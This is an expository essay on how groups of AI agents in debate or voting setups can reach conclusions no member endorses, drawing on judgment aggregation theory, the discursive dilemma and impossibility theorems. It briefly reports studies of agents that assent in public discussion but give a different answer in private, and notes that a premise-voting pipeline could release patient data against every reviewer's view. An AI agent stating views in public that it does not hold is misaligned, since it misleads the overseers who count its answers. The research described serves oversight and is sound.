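# When Groups of AI Agents Reach Conclusions That No Member Endorses

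## Deliberating AI agents and what counts as endorsing a conclusion

Some AI systems answer a question by giving it to a group of language models, which exchange messages and then return one joint answer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model with a role, a task and the ability to exchange messages with others. Many agents also have memory and tools such as web search.

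A group of AI agents can return an answer that none of its members gave at the start, or even one that every member would reject if asked alone. The user sees a single answer either way, so can't tell which has happened. Designers hope that members will pool their facts and find a better answer, not that they will all go along with one that none of them would give alone. To tell these cases apart, we need an account of what it means for a language model to endorse a conclusion, and of when it does so.

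### How a debate runs

The best-known way to get a joint answer is multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several agents first answer the same question separately. Each then receives the others' answers, usually with their reasoning, and writes a revised answer. The exchange repeats for some number of rounds, and the system returns a final answer. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. The agents often converge, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it. In some of the published examples, every agent starts with a wrong answer and the group ends with the right one, so a conclusion that no member gave at first can be better than all of their initial answers.

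*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents work on a mathematical problem whose correct answer is 13. Working alone, they answer 17, 17 and 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the first agent finds an error in its own and changes its answer to 13. The majority answer is now 13, but a vote taken a round earlier would have returned 17.

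Researchers do not agree on what makes something a debate. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies and found that some definitions require a common answer at the end, some do not, and some put a judge in charge. Their own criteria ask for at least two agents that work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds. That excludes a single agent checking its own work, and it excludes a team that splits a job into parts and passes the results along. (Oversight by debate, in which two systems argue opposing sides before a judge who may know less than they do, is a method of supervision and has a different purpose.)

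The last step, combining several answers into one, varies more than the other steps. Of the 97 designs in which Motger and colleagues could identify a definite method, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required consensus. The rest used scores, weighted votes, averages or a judge's evaluation of the arguments.

A vote can record very little about what an agent thinks. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Lars Benedikt Kaesberg and colleagues print the prompts for one voting procedure. One prompt tells each agent to extract the solution from its previous response and remove explanations and any statements of agreement or disagreement. Another shows the agent a numbered list of everyone's solutions and asks for only the number of the best one. An agent may pick a solution other than its own, and the count will not show why.

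Under a consensus requirement, the agents keep deliberating until they all give the same answer. Because they may never agree, designers usually cap the number of rounds, and a few designs have a judge decide if the agents still disagree. Other systems have one agent read the discussion and write the answer, without counting the agents' answers. In the survey, a judge of this kind made the final decision in 39.1% of designs. This method allows the most freedom of any described here, because the judge can combine what the others said into something that none of them said.

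### Systems in use

Commercial systems in 2026 tend to present the conclusion of the agent that writes the answer. According to SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, a developers' guide to a version of the Grok model then in beta, 4 or 16 agents discuss a user's query and a leader agent synthesises the discussion into a reply. The user gets the leader's final response and its tool calls. The system returns the other agents' reasoning and outputs only if the developer requests them, and then in encrypted form. The user therefore has no direct way to check whether any of the other agents gave the leader's conclusion.

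OpenAI offers a feature, also in beta, in which a root agent creates subagents, gives each a bounded task and writes the final answer. It works with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. In one of the company's examples, three agents review code, one for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests. This is closer to division of labour than to debate, but the example's instructions call for reconciling conflicting findings, and the reconciled review need not match what any one subagent reported. The developer can at least see which agent produced each output, because outputs are labelled with the agent's name.

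Microsoft takes a different approach with Model Council, an early-access option in Microsoft Copilot's Researcher agent. A GPT model and a Claude model research the same question at the same time. The user receives both full reports and a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. Microsoft describes no exchange between the models, and the user can check the summary against each model's own report.

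### Judgment sets, profiles and aggregation rules

Groups often have to settle several questions at once, some of which bear on others. Judgment aggregation theory has terms for describing this, which a small example can introduce. Suppose three agents review a proposed change to a program. They must say whether the change passes every test and whether the team should adopt it. All three accept that the team should adopt the change only if it passes.

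| | Does it pass every test? | Should the team adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No |
| Agent C | No | No |

Each row is a judgment set, meaning one member's answers to all the linked questions, and the three rows together are the profile. The question about the tests is a premise because its answer serves as a reason, and the question about adoption is the conclusion. In this example the premise limits the conclusion but doesn't settle it, so Agent B can consistently think the change passes and still oppose it.

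An aggregation rule turns each possible profile into a single group judgment set. If the rule is a majority vote on each question, the group holds that the change passes and that the team should not adopt it, each by two votes to one. If the rule is to copy Agent A's answers, the group holds that the change passes and that the team should adopt it. The same members' answers can therefore lead to different group conclusions under different rules. With two yes-or-no questions and an odd number of consistent members, majority voting always gives a consistent result. With three questions, the result can be inconsistent, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

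Debate only partly fits this picture. An aggregation rule takes the members' answers as given, but discussion changes those answers before any rule is applied, so each round has its own profile. An agent that writes the final answer is not strictly an aggregation rule, because it reads arguments as well as answers and may return different text on different runs even if every member's judgment set stays the same. Consensus also falls short, because it returns nothing where members differ.

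A judgment set contains reasons as well as a conclusion, and members can agree on one without agreeing on the other. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) studies this in groups of five agents, using an index from political science to measure each group before and after discussion. Each member rates a list of considerations and ranks a few policies. For every pair of members, the index compares how similar their ratings are with how similar their rankings are, and it falls as the gap between the two grows. Two members therefore lower the score if they rank the policies alike but rate the considerations differently, but not if they disagree equally sharply about both.

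### Three tests of endorsement

Endorsing a conclusion means giving it as one's own answer. An agent can do this at three different points, so a claim that it "agreed" is hard to assess until we know which point is meant.

The earliest is the private answer an agent gives before discussion, when it has read nothing from its peers. *Phantom Consensus* (2026), a study of nine models, begins by recording this answer so that the researchers can compare it with the group's later public outcome.

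The next kind of endorsement is the public answer an agent gives during discussion, either in a message that the other agents read or in a vote that the system counts. Expressions of agreement are a poor substitute for this answer. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Across the committee types, agents marked 70.7–96.3% of their replies as strong agreement when told to be friendly, and 9.5–19.3% when told to be hostile. Yet over a whole debate, an agent's last chosen option matched its initial one in 92.2–96.6% of cases. A test of public endorsement should therefore look at which answer an agent gives and ignore how warmly it replies to its peers.

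Last, the researcher can ask the agent the original question again in private after the discussion, using a separate call to the model. The agent can still see the discussion, but its peers can't see the reply. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, do this in every round and tell the agent that nobody will see its answer. An agent's private answer can differ from its public one. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, describe agents that assent to a claim in the chat but deny it in private, and agents that do the reverse.

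The example of 17 and 13 shows that the tests can give different results. The first agent answered 17 before discussion and 13 during it, so the conclusion 13 fails the test based on prior answers but passes the one based on public answers. Ruan and colleagues report no private answer afterwards, but suppose a supervisor asks for one. If the agent again answers 13, it didn't endorse 13 earlier only because it had made a mistake, which it has since corrected. If it answers 17, the majority for 13 depends on an answer that the agent gives only in public, and a count of private answers could be two to one against 13. The correct answer is 13 in either case, since a conclusion's truth doesn't depend on whether the agents endorse it.

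A group's conclusion is unendorsed at a given point if no member gives it at that point. This is weaker than rejection, because on an open question, an agent that has never given some answer may not have thought of it, and might accept it at once on seeing it. To show the strongest case, in which every member rejects the conclusion, a supervisor would have to put it to each agent separately and get a "no" each time.

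### Endorsement without belief

The researchers who collect agents' private answers mostly avoid treating them as what the agents really believe. Mansuri and colleagues use the private answer as a measurement and do not claim that it is the model's belief. Qian holds that no agreement label, reply text or change of answer can establish an underlying belief by itself. Evidence from inside the model does not settle what an agent believes either. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) read the internal activity of agents that had given in to a majority. They call an agent a silent dissenter if it still represents the premise behind its original answer, and they specify that "dissent" refers to that represented premise and not to a belief.

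It is enough here to say that an agent endorses a conclusion under given conditions if it reliably gives that conclusion as its own answer under those conditions. These conditions include the text the agent has received and any information in it about who will read its reply. Reliability matters because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A single private reply is therefore weak evidence of endorsement, and a supervisor would do better to ask several times. A changed answer also does not by itself show that the discussion changed it, since the agent might have answered differently anyway. In one experiment, Qian addresses this by comparing the effect of a peer's argument with that of neutral filler text of the same length.

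On this reading, the private answer after discussion is what the same model returns when it still has the transcript but no longer has an audience. If the agent keeps no other memory of the discussion, removing the transcript as well restores the conditions under which it answered before the discussion.

An agent's private answer seems to be just one more output, with no better claim than the public one to be the agent's view. Mansuri and colleagues acknowledge that private replies may reflect the context or the wording of the question. Comparing the two answers is still useful, whether or not either one shows what the agent believes. If an agent's answer depends on whether its peers can read it, a count of public answers is a bad guide to what the same model will say when someone consults it alone.

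There are four main ways a group can reach a conclusion that its members do not endorse. Checking whether any member endorsed the conclusion before discussion cannot separate the harmless ways from the rest, because even a group that pools its evidence soundly can reach a conclusion that no member endorsed beforehand.

| Route | What the group does | Test the conclusion fails |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on linked questions | It votes on the premises and derives a conclusion from the results | The private answer before discussion, and also the public answer if members state their own view of the conclusion |
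| Pooled evidence | It combines facts that different members hold | The private answer before discussion |
| Positions moved by discussion | Its members change their answers after reading one another | The private answer before discussion |
| Assent without acceptance | Its members give an answer in public that they do not give alone | The private answer afterwards |

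## How majority votes on the reasons can produce a conclusion every member rejects

Votes on linked questions can commit a group to a conclusion that its members reject, even if every member reasons correctly and no member defers to another. The problem became well known through the study of courts. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) pointed out that theories of adjudication did not account for the fact that appeal judges decide cases as a group. In the standard example, from their paper *The One and the Many* (1993), three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

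| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority rulings in the bottom row contradict each other. The court holds, each by two votes to one, that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that the defendant isn't liable. This happens because different judges form each majority. A and C find a contract, B and C find a breach, and only C finds both.

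The court still needs a verdict. It can count the votes on liability and find for the defendant, which is the conclusion-based procedure. Or it can vote on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, apply the law to the results, and find against the defendant, which is the premise-based procedure. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) write that in such cases a group can reach a rational set of views about the reasons by voting on them, or about the outcomes by voting on those, but not both.

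Lawyers named this the doctrinal paradox because legal doctrine links the findings to the verdict. The philosopher Philip Pettit renamed it the discursive dilemma. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) defends the new name by arguing that any group that judges on the basis of reasons can face the problem, and that the group faces a hard choice, not strictly a paradox. The two versions also differ technically. According to *Judgment aggregation*, an online bibliography by the political theorist Christian List, early presentations held the legal rule fixed, while later ones had members vote on it as another proposition. All three judges accept the rule here, so voting on it does not change the result.

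If the court bases its verdict on its findings about the contract and the breach, two of its three judges reject that verdict. Judge C accepts it, so the contract case is not an example of unanimous rejection.

### Three reviewers and a dataset

Adding another condition can leave no member who supports the conclusion. Suppose three AI reviewers decide whether a hospital may release a medical dataset to an outside researcher. All three accept the hospital's rule, which is to release the data if and only if the dataset is anonymised, the patients' consent covers the proposed use, and the recipient is authorised to hold the data.

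| | Anonymised? | Consent covers the use? | Recipient authorised? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one. If the system applies the hospital's rule to those three results, it releases the dataset, although all three reviewers would vote against releasing it.

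A system could release data against every reviewer's judgment without anybody noticing. For example, reviewers might vote on three conditions for release, with a short program that sends the data once a majority has approved each condition. The reviewers never vote on the release itself. Each reviewer's objection appears only as a lost vote on one condition, so the log would contain three approvals and no objection to the release.

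Pettit describes a case with the same structure in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). The employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. One employee doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the protection would work, and the third can't bear the loss. If a chairperson took a show of hands on each question and derived the decision from the results, the chairperson would announce a pay sacrifice that every employee opposes. Pettit's 2001 paper has a version in which the employees consider only the danger and the protection. One of them supports the sacrifice in that version, because when each of two conditions wins a majority among three voters, at least one voter must accept both.

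### Why it takes three conditions

Take a group with an odd number of members, n, that accepts a conclusion if and only if k conditions all hold. If every member rejects the conclusion, each must deny at least one condition, so there are at least n denials altogether. If every condition passes, at most (n − 1)/2 members deny any one of them, so there are at most k(n − 1)/2 denials. Both can be true only if

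k(n − 1)/2 ≥ n, or equivalently k ≥ 2 + 2/(n − 1).

The right-hand side is always greater than 2, so two conditions are never enough. It equals 3 for a group of three and is smaller for larger groups. Three conditions are therefore enough for any odd-sized group of three or more, provided the members spread their denials evenly across the conditions.

If a majority of three members accepts each of three conditions but every member rejects the conclusion, each member must deny exactly one condition, and no two may deny the same one. The prize committee that Carr describes in *Deliberation verses outcome* has three members and three criteria but does not meet this requirement. A student must have high grades, an outstanding thesis and enough extra-curricular activities to qualify. The dean denies that the thesis is outstanding, the registrar denies that the activities suffice, and everybody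 accepts the grades. The faculty member therefore thinks the student meets all three criteria and favours awarding the prize.

In an even-sized group, the number of conditions needed to produce a conclusion every member rejects depends on how the group treats ties. With four reviewers, two conditions are enough if a tied vote counts as a pass, because a different pair can deny each one. If a condition needs a strict majority, it can pass with only one reviewer denying it, so four conditions are needed for every reviewer to reject the group's conclusion.

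### When any one reason is enough

Some conclusions need only one of several possible reasons. Pettit takes an example from Kornhauser and Sager in which a court must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant's confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three favour a retrial, yet the court votes down each ground by two to one. If there were three possible grounds and each judge accepted a different one, all three would favour a retrial, but the court would still reject every ground.

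This case has the same structure as the dataset case. The hospital's rule is logically equivalent to a rule to withhold the data if the dataset identifies patients, the consent doesn't cover the use, or the recipient is unauthorised. If the reviewers kept the same views, each would accept one ground for withholding, but the group would vote down all three and release the data.

The rewording affects how people judge the result. Pettit generally favours letting the premises decide, but he admits that refusing the retrial would be implausible and suggests that the court could treat this as a sign that it should revise one of its votes on the grounds. Releasing the data looks similarly implausible when the conditions for release are restated as grounds for withholding. If refusing the retrial is wrong, it is hard to see why wording the rule differently should make the release acceptable.

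### How often it happens

Suppose three members judge two conditions independently, and each is equally likely to accept both, only the first, only the second, or neither. There are then 4³ = 64 equally likely combinations of judgments. The weaker dilemma arises only if one member accepts both conditions, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. This can happen in six ways, so the probability is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

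For unanimous rejection with three conditions, let p be the probability that a reviewer accepts a condition, and let all nine answers be independent. Every profile of the dataset kind has six acceptances and three denials, and there are again six such profiles, so the probability is

6p⁶(1 − p)³.

The probability of this outcome is about 1.2% at p = 1/2 and peaks at 2.0% at p = 2/3. At higher p, the reviewers deny too few conditions for all of them to reject the conclusion, and at lower p, the conditions tend not to win a majority.

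Those percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the group releases nothing. Among releases alone, the share that every reviewer opposes is higher. It is 9.4% at p = 1/2, where the group releases data in only one case in eight, and 4.8% at p = 2/3.

Longer checklists make a large difference too. With three reviewers and k conditions, the probability of unanimous rejection is p²ᵏ[(3 − 2p)ᵏ − 3(2 − p)ᵏ + 3 − pᵏ], which gives these values:

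| Chance that a reviewer accepts a condition | 3 conditions | 5 conditions | 10 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.0% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 15.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 12.9% |

If reviewers each pass 90% of the items on a ten-item checklist, then in about one case in eight the group would approve something that every reviewer opposes. A long list gives each reviewer many chances to find a fault, but if reviewers seldom find the same fault, the majority outvotes each objection.

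List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), revised in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, calculates how likely larger groups are to face the weaker dilemma, in which a majority rejects the conclusion. In the special case where all four judgment sets are equally likely, the probability rises from 9.4% with three members towards 25% as the group grows. The probability tends to 1 if each member is more likely than not to accept each condition but less likely than not to accept both, and to 0 if any of those inequalities is reversed. The rise towards 1 can be fast. If each member accepts both conditions, only the first, or only the second with probability 0.33 each, the dilemma arises in 22% of cases with three members, 62% with eleven and 91% with thirty-one.

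List also considers how accurate the members are. Suppose both conditions are true, and members judge each one correctly with a probability above one half. In large groups, the dilemma becomes almost certain if that probability is below √0.5, about 71%, and disappears if it is higher. With more conditions, the threshold rises to the k-th root of 0.5, which is 79% for three conditions and 93% for ten. If at least one condition is false, large groups of better-than-chance members avoid the dilemma because they nearly always reject the false condition.

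Unanimous rejection becomes less likely as a group grows, because a single supporter is enough to prevent it. If each reviewer independently accepts each of a release's three conditions with probability p, the chance that all n reviewers reject the release is (1 − p³)ⁿ. At p = 2/3, this is 35% for three reviewers and less than 0.1% for twenty-one, regardless of how the majority votes on the conditions. Conclusions that every member rejects are therefore mainly a problem for small groups, such as the three-agent debates that Du and colleagues mostly ran.

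All these figures assume independent answers, which AI reviewers may well not give. List notes that a dilemma becomes drastically less probable when each member's answers on different conditions are highly dependent on one another. In the dataset case, a reviewer that either passes everything or fails everything never denies exactly one condition, so the pattern can't arise. Similarity between reviewers also lowers the probability. When three copies of one model return identical judgment sets, they all agree with the group's conclusion. If their judgment sets are identical in half of all cases and independent in the rest, the probability of a dilemma falls by half.

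Specialisation, by contrast, makes majority votes more likely to approve something every reviewer rejects. Suppose each reviewer concentrates on a different condition and denies it 70% of the time, but denies each of the other two only 10% of the time. The probability of this outcome is then about 18%, nine times the maximum the formula gives for identical, independent reviewers. OpenAI's code-review example divides concerns among three agents in a similar way, although those agents don't vote. Designers who choose varied reviewers to catch more faults should therefore be careful about letting a majority overrule whichever reviewer finds one.

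Data from real votes are sparse. List cites a study of a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental propositions, where fewer than 6% of sampled voters endorsed the winning combination. Votes like these could produce a dilemma, but none arose because nobody voted on a further conclusion that depended on all three propositions.

### Why not vote only on the conclusion?

The hospital could ask its reviewers directly whether to release the data, and all three would say no. A commenter on *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about Pettit's work, defends this approach for the contract case. The commenter argues that the court should acquit because two of the three judges think the defendant isn't liable, and that the findings on the contract and the breach don't imply otherwise because a different majority supports each. Inferring liability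 from those findings would be like inferring that somebody believes two claims because one person believes the first and another believes the second.

That is logically correct, and the dataset case gives it some statistical support. Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of holding before anyone votes, and each reviewer judges it correctly with probability c, independently of everything else. If the reviewers vote two to one that a condition holds, the probability that it does is c, because the no cancels one of the yeses. The probability that all three conditions hold is c³. If reviewers are right 70% of the time, releasing the dataset would be correct only 34% of the time. They would need to be right more than 79% of the time for the release to be correct more often than not, and the hospital would presumably want much better odds than that.

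Pettit answers that many groups have to settle their reasons as well as their conclusion. An outside authority may require a group to decide on stated grounds, as it does with promotions committees and trustees. People affected by a decision also need to know the reasons for it in order to contest it. If the company's employees vote down the pay sacrifice, someone may ask what the group thinks about the danger and the protection. The majority answers would support the sacrifice the group has just refused. Pettit calls such a group "inherently unconversable" because nobody can hold it to its reasons.

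One could reply that each member can give their own reasons, as judges do in separate opinions. Pettit answers that a group outlasts its members and often has too many of them for anyone to question. With three AI reviewers and complete logs, the number of members is little obstacle, but turnover is a greater one because a developer may replace the models while the group's decisions stay in effect.

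The argument about time, which Pettit develops most fully in the 2003 chapter, is harder to avoid. A group with a continuing purpose accumulates judgments, and eventually its past judgments imply an answer to a new question. Pettit's example is a political party that votes against raising taxes in March and for more defence spending in June, then votes in September on whether to spend more on everything else. One member opposes the tax rise and wants more for defence and less for the rest. Another also opposes the tax rise, but wants less for defence and more for the rest. The third wants all three increases. Each member's position is coherent, but the majority votes commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes.

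The party treated each question as a separate conclusion, never as a premise, and the contradiction arose because it kept the results. The hospital's reviewers could face the same problem if they settled anonymisation in January for an internal audit, consent in March for a different project, and the recipient's status in June, and then voted unanimously in July against the release. Voting only on the conclusion avoids the dilemma on a single occasion, but not when a group has to stand by its earlier answers.

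According to Pettit, such a group can't put up with the contradiction, because actions based on conflicting judgments don't advance a single purpose. Nor can it always drop the earlier judgment, because nobody would then take its commitments seriously. So it must often let past judgments decide new questions, even against its members' present views. "Often" leaves room for exceptions, and Pettit accepts that a group may sometimes keep its conclusion and revise a premise instead. The argument therefore gives the hospital a reason to make its record consistent, but no reason to release the data. Three noes on the release seem a good reason to reopen the votes on the conditions. (Kornhauser and Sager would have a court vote on which method to use, and impossibility theorems rule out any general escape that still settles each question separately.)

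If the hospital refuses the release and leaves the record as it is, it will have trouble explaining why. It can tell the researcher that every reviewer objected, but it can't name a condition that the group found unmet. The researcher can answer each objection by pointing to the group's vote that the condition was met.

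## Why issue-by-issue voting cannot guarantee consistent answers

A group that gets contradictory answers from majority votes might try a different threshold, such as two thirds. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members who judge two unrelated claims, p and q, together with "p and q" and the negation of each. No aggregation rule for such a group meets all four of these conditions:

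- The rule works for every profile in which each member's judgment set is complete and consistent.
- The group's own judgment set is complete and consistent, and it includes whatever follows from the claims the group accepts.
- The rule treats members equally, so swapping two members' judgment sets never changes the result.
- The rule settles each claim only from the members' answers to that claim, and does so in the same way for every claim.

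The proof needs only a little counting. Equal treatment means that the result can't depend on who accepts a claim, only on how many do. Because the same rule applies to every claim, the result can't depend on which claim it is either. So if two claims have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. Now take three members whose views follow the same pattern as the judges' in the contract case:

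| | p | q | p and q | Not both p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The claims "p", "q" and "not both" have two supporters each, so the group accepts all three or none. It can't accept all three, because they can't all be true. If it accepts none, it has rejected "not both" and must therefore accept "p and q". But that implies p, which it has also rejected.

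The argument extends to five, seven or more members by adding them in pairs, with one member of each pair accepting both p and q and the other accepting neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the three counts stay equal. In an even-sized group, half the members can accept "p and q" while the other half deny it, and the group must then accept either both the claim and its negation or neither.

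This argument does not depend on majority rule, so a two-thirds rule fails for the same reason, as does a rule under which the minority always wins.

### Which links between questions cause the problem

Majority voting gives consistent answers when each constraint links at most two yes-or-no questions. Suppose members may not answer yes to both of two questions. If a majority says yes to each, the two majorities share at least one member, and that member has broken the constraint. Three majorities need not share a member, so this argument fails for constraints that link three questions. Grandi (2018) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting in odd-sized groups is always consistent if the constraints can be broken down into ones that each link at most two questions, and that otherwise some combination of individually consistent answers produces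 a contradiction.

Inconsistency can arise even when the questions aren't premises and conclusions. One of Grandi's examples has three voters and three proposals, with a budget that covers only two. If each voter approves a different pair, every proposal wins by two votes to one and the group overspends. Three agents choosing which features to build could overspend in the same way.

Dropping equal treatment helps very little. *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005; published 2007) keeps the other conditions and shows that the only rules left are dictatorships, under which the group always copies the same member. (For some sets of questions, the group could also always give the opposite of one member's answers.) The questions must meet two requirements for this result to hold. There must be three or more claims that can't all be true, although any smaller selection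 of them can. It must also be possible to make some such set consistent by negating an even number of its claims. The claims "p", "q" and "not both" meet both requirements, since negating p and q removes the contradiction.

The requirement about even numbers excludes a few unusual cases. If the questions are p, q and whether p and q have the same answer, a group of three can accept a claim exactly when an odd number of members accept it. The group's answers never conflict, but a claim passes with one yes vote and fails with two.

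A further theorem in the same paper allows a different rule for each question, as long as the group still settles each question separately and accepts whatever all its members accept. Dictatorship is again the only possibility if a chain of implications leads from every claim to every other, including its own negation. Each step in a chain may assume some other claims. Dokow and Holzman proved the same result independently and showed that, with at least three members and a finite list of questions, some other rule is always possible when the questions are linked less tightly than this.

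The judgments in a ranking are linked this tightly, which connects the theorem to a much older one by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A ranking is a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y", and if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x must be better than z. Suppose three agents rank three plans x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can produce a group ranking from every combination of members' rankings, respect unanimous preferences and rank each pair solely from the members' rankings of that pair. Dietrich and List translate Arrow's conditions into conditions on judgments and derive his theorem, for rankings without ties, as a special case of their own.

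### From yes-or-no questions to quantities

Agents often have to estimate numbers, and voting on each number separately can produce similar inconsistencies. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) give the example of three experts forecasting a country's economy. All three accept that GDP equals output per worker multiplied by the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
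|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's GDP estimate equals their output per worker times their number of workers, but this does not hold for the panel's medians or averages. The median output per worker and median number of workers, both from Expert 3, imply a GDP of 2,756 billion. That is 144 billion less than the median GDP estimate, which comes from Expert 1. The averages imply 3,090 billion, about 74 billion more than the average GDP estimate, because multiplying them ignores that the experts who expect more workers also expect each worker to produce less.

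The paper's first theorem shows that the difficulty extends beyond medians and averages. It lists six conditions that no rule can meet together for any "non-simple" problem. A problem is non-simple if some combination of answers to three or more questions is impossible, but removing any one of those answers makes the rest possible together. For example, an output of 106,000 per worker, 26 million workers and a GDP of 2,900 billion can't all be right, but any two of them can.

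| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every profile of consistent judgment sets | The median, used only when members' views line up |
| Collective rationality | The group's answers are consistent | The median of each quantity |
| Anonymity | Swapping members' judgment sets changes nothing | Copying one member |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the group splits into two camps, each with its own judgment set, and one camp wins, it would still win if the camps exchanged judgment sets | The lowest estimate of each quantity |
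| Issuewise independence | The group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to that question | Median output per worker times median number of workers |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member switches to the group's judgment set, the group keeps it | The average of each quantity |

### What it costs to give up a condition

Dietrich and List think that the first four conditions are hard to drop and that the last two are more open to challenge. They are thinking mainly of committees and expert panels, though they also mention AI agents. The drawbacks of dropping a condition seem rather different when the members are AI agents.

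Collective rationality includes completeness, which a group can give up by leaving some questions open. List and Pettit report that the group avoids contradictions if it accepts a claim, or its negation, only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members do, where k is the number of questions. Fewer than 1/k of the members then dissent from each accepted answer. Even if no member dissents more than once, the dissenters can't make up the whole group, so at least one member accepts everything the group accepts. That member also accepts whatever follows from those answers, so the group never commits itself to something that every member rejects.

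The hospital's reviewers had four questions, so each answer would need more than three quarters of the votes, which means all three reviewers would have to agree. They would refuse the release unanimously but make no finding on any of the conditions. Lower thresholds don't guarantee consistent answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes a supermajority rule that requires 66% of the agents to agree. Two out of three agents meet that threshold, so applying the rule to each question in the contract case would produce the same contradiction.

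List and Pettit object that a group which needs near-unanimity would seldom get anything done. This objection matters less for AI agents that can pass an open question to a person, but it matters a great deal if the software treats an open question as permission to go ahead. Giving up consistency would bring back the original problem of inconsistent answers.

Anonymity protects people's claim to an equal say. Copies of a language model have no obvious claim to one, so the case for giving each agent one vote has to rest on accuracy. That case is weak if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. The agents in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* are a single model with different personas, and simple voting gives each persona one vote. Different models' errors can also overlap heavily. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine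 language models was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) criticises majority voting for ignoring this kind of correlation and proposes rules that account for it, one of which gives models different weights.

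Weighting agents' votes may make a panel more accurate, but it doesn't guarantee consistent answers. If three agents have weights of 3, 2 and 2, any two of them still outvote the third, so the contract case has the same result. The dictatorship theorem implies that no choice of weights can guarantee consistency unless one agent outweighs all the others combined.

A designer who wants to get consistency by treating agents unequally must therefore put one agent in charge. List and Pettit suggest a milder version, in which someone with special authority decides only when the votes conflict, and the members can appeal. For AI agents, a human supervisor could have this authority. The designer could also pick an agent at random each time and adopt its whole judgment set. The theorems don't cover this method, because they concern rules that always give the same result for the same profile. The group's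 answers would be consistent, and at least one member would hold them, but the chosen agent might be the least reliable.

Pairwise neutrality seems much less compelling for safety checks than Dietrich and List suggest. Suppose any one of the hospital's three reviewers can veto any condition or the release itself. All three accept the release exactly when all three accept every condition, so the group's answers are always consistent. This rule settles each question separately and treats the reviewers equally. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to it because the rule makes yes harder to reach than no. The later theorem doesn't apply because no chain of implications in a checklist leads from a failed condition to a passed one.

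With a veto, a single mistake can block a good decision. Suppose ten conditions all hold, and each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly failing each one, with all errors independent. All thirty answers will be yes only about 4% of the time. Such frequent refusals may be acceptable for patient data, where a refusal leads to a second look, but not for a routine software change. The veto also doesn't work for every kind of problem, and Arrow's theorem shows that no similar rule can work for rankings.

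### The case for and against settling each question separately

Issuewise independence is the condition that most practical methods give up. The main argument for keeping it is that without it, as Dietrich and List prove, some member can sometimes manipulate the group's answer to one question by misreporting its views on another. Independence also lets anyone verify an answer from the votes on that question alone, and it ensures that adding a question to the list can't change the group's answers to the others.

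The argument against taking the median of the experts' GDP estimates directly is that it discards relevant information. If GDP is the product of output per worker and number of workers, the experts' estimates of those two quantities bear on it, and Dietrich and List ask why the panel should ignore them. The panel could instead multiply the median estimates of the two quantities, much as a court can vote on the premises and derive the verdict from them.

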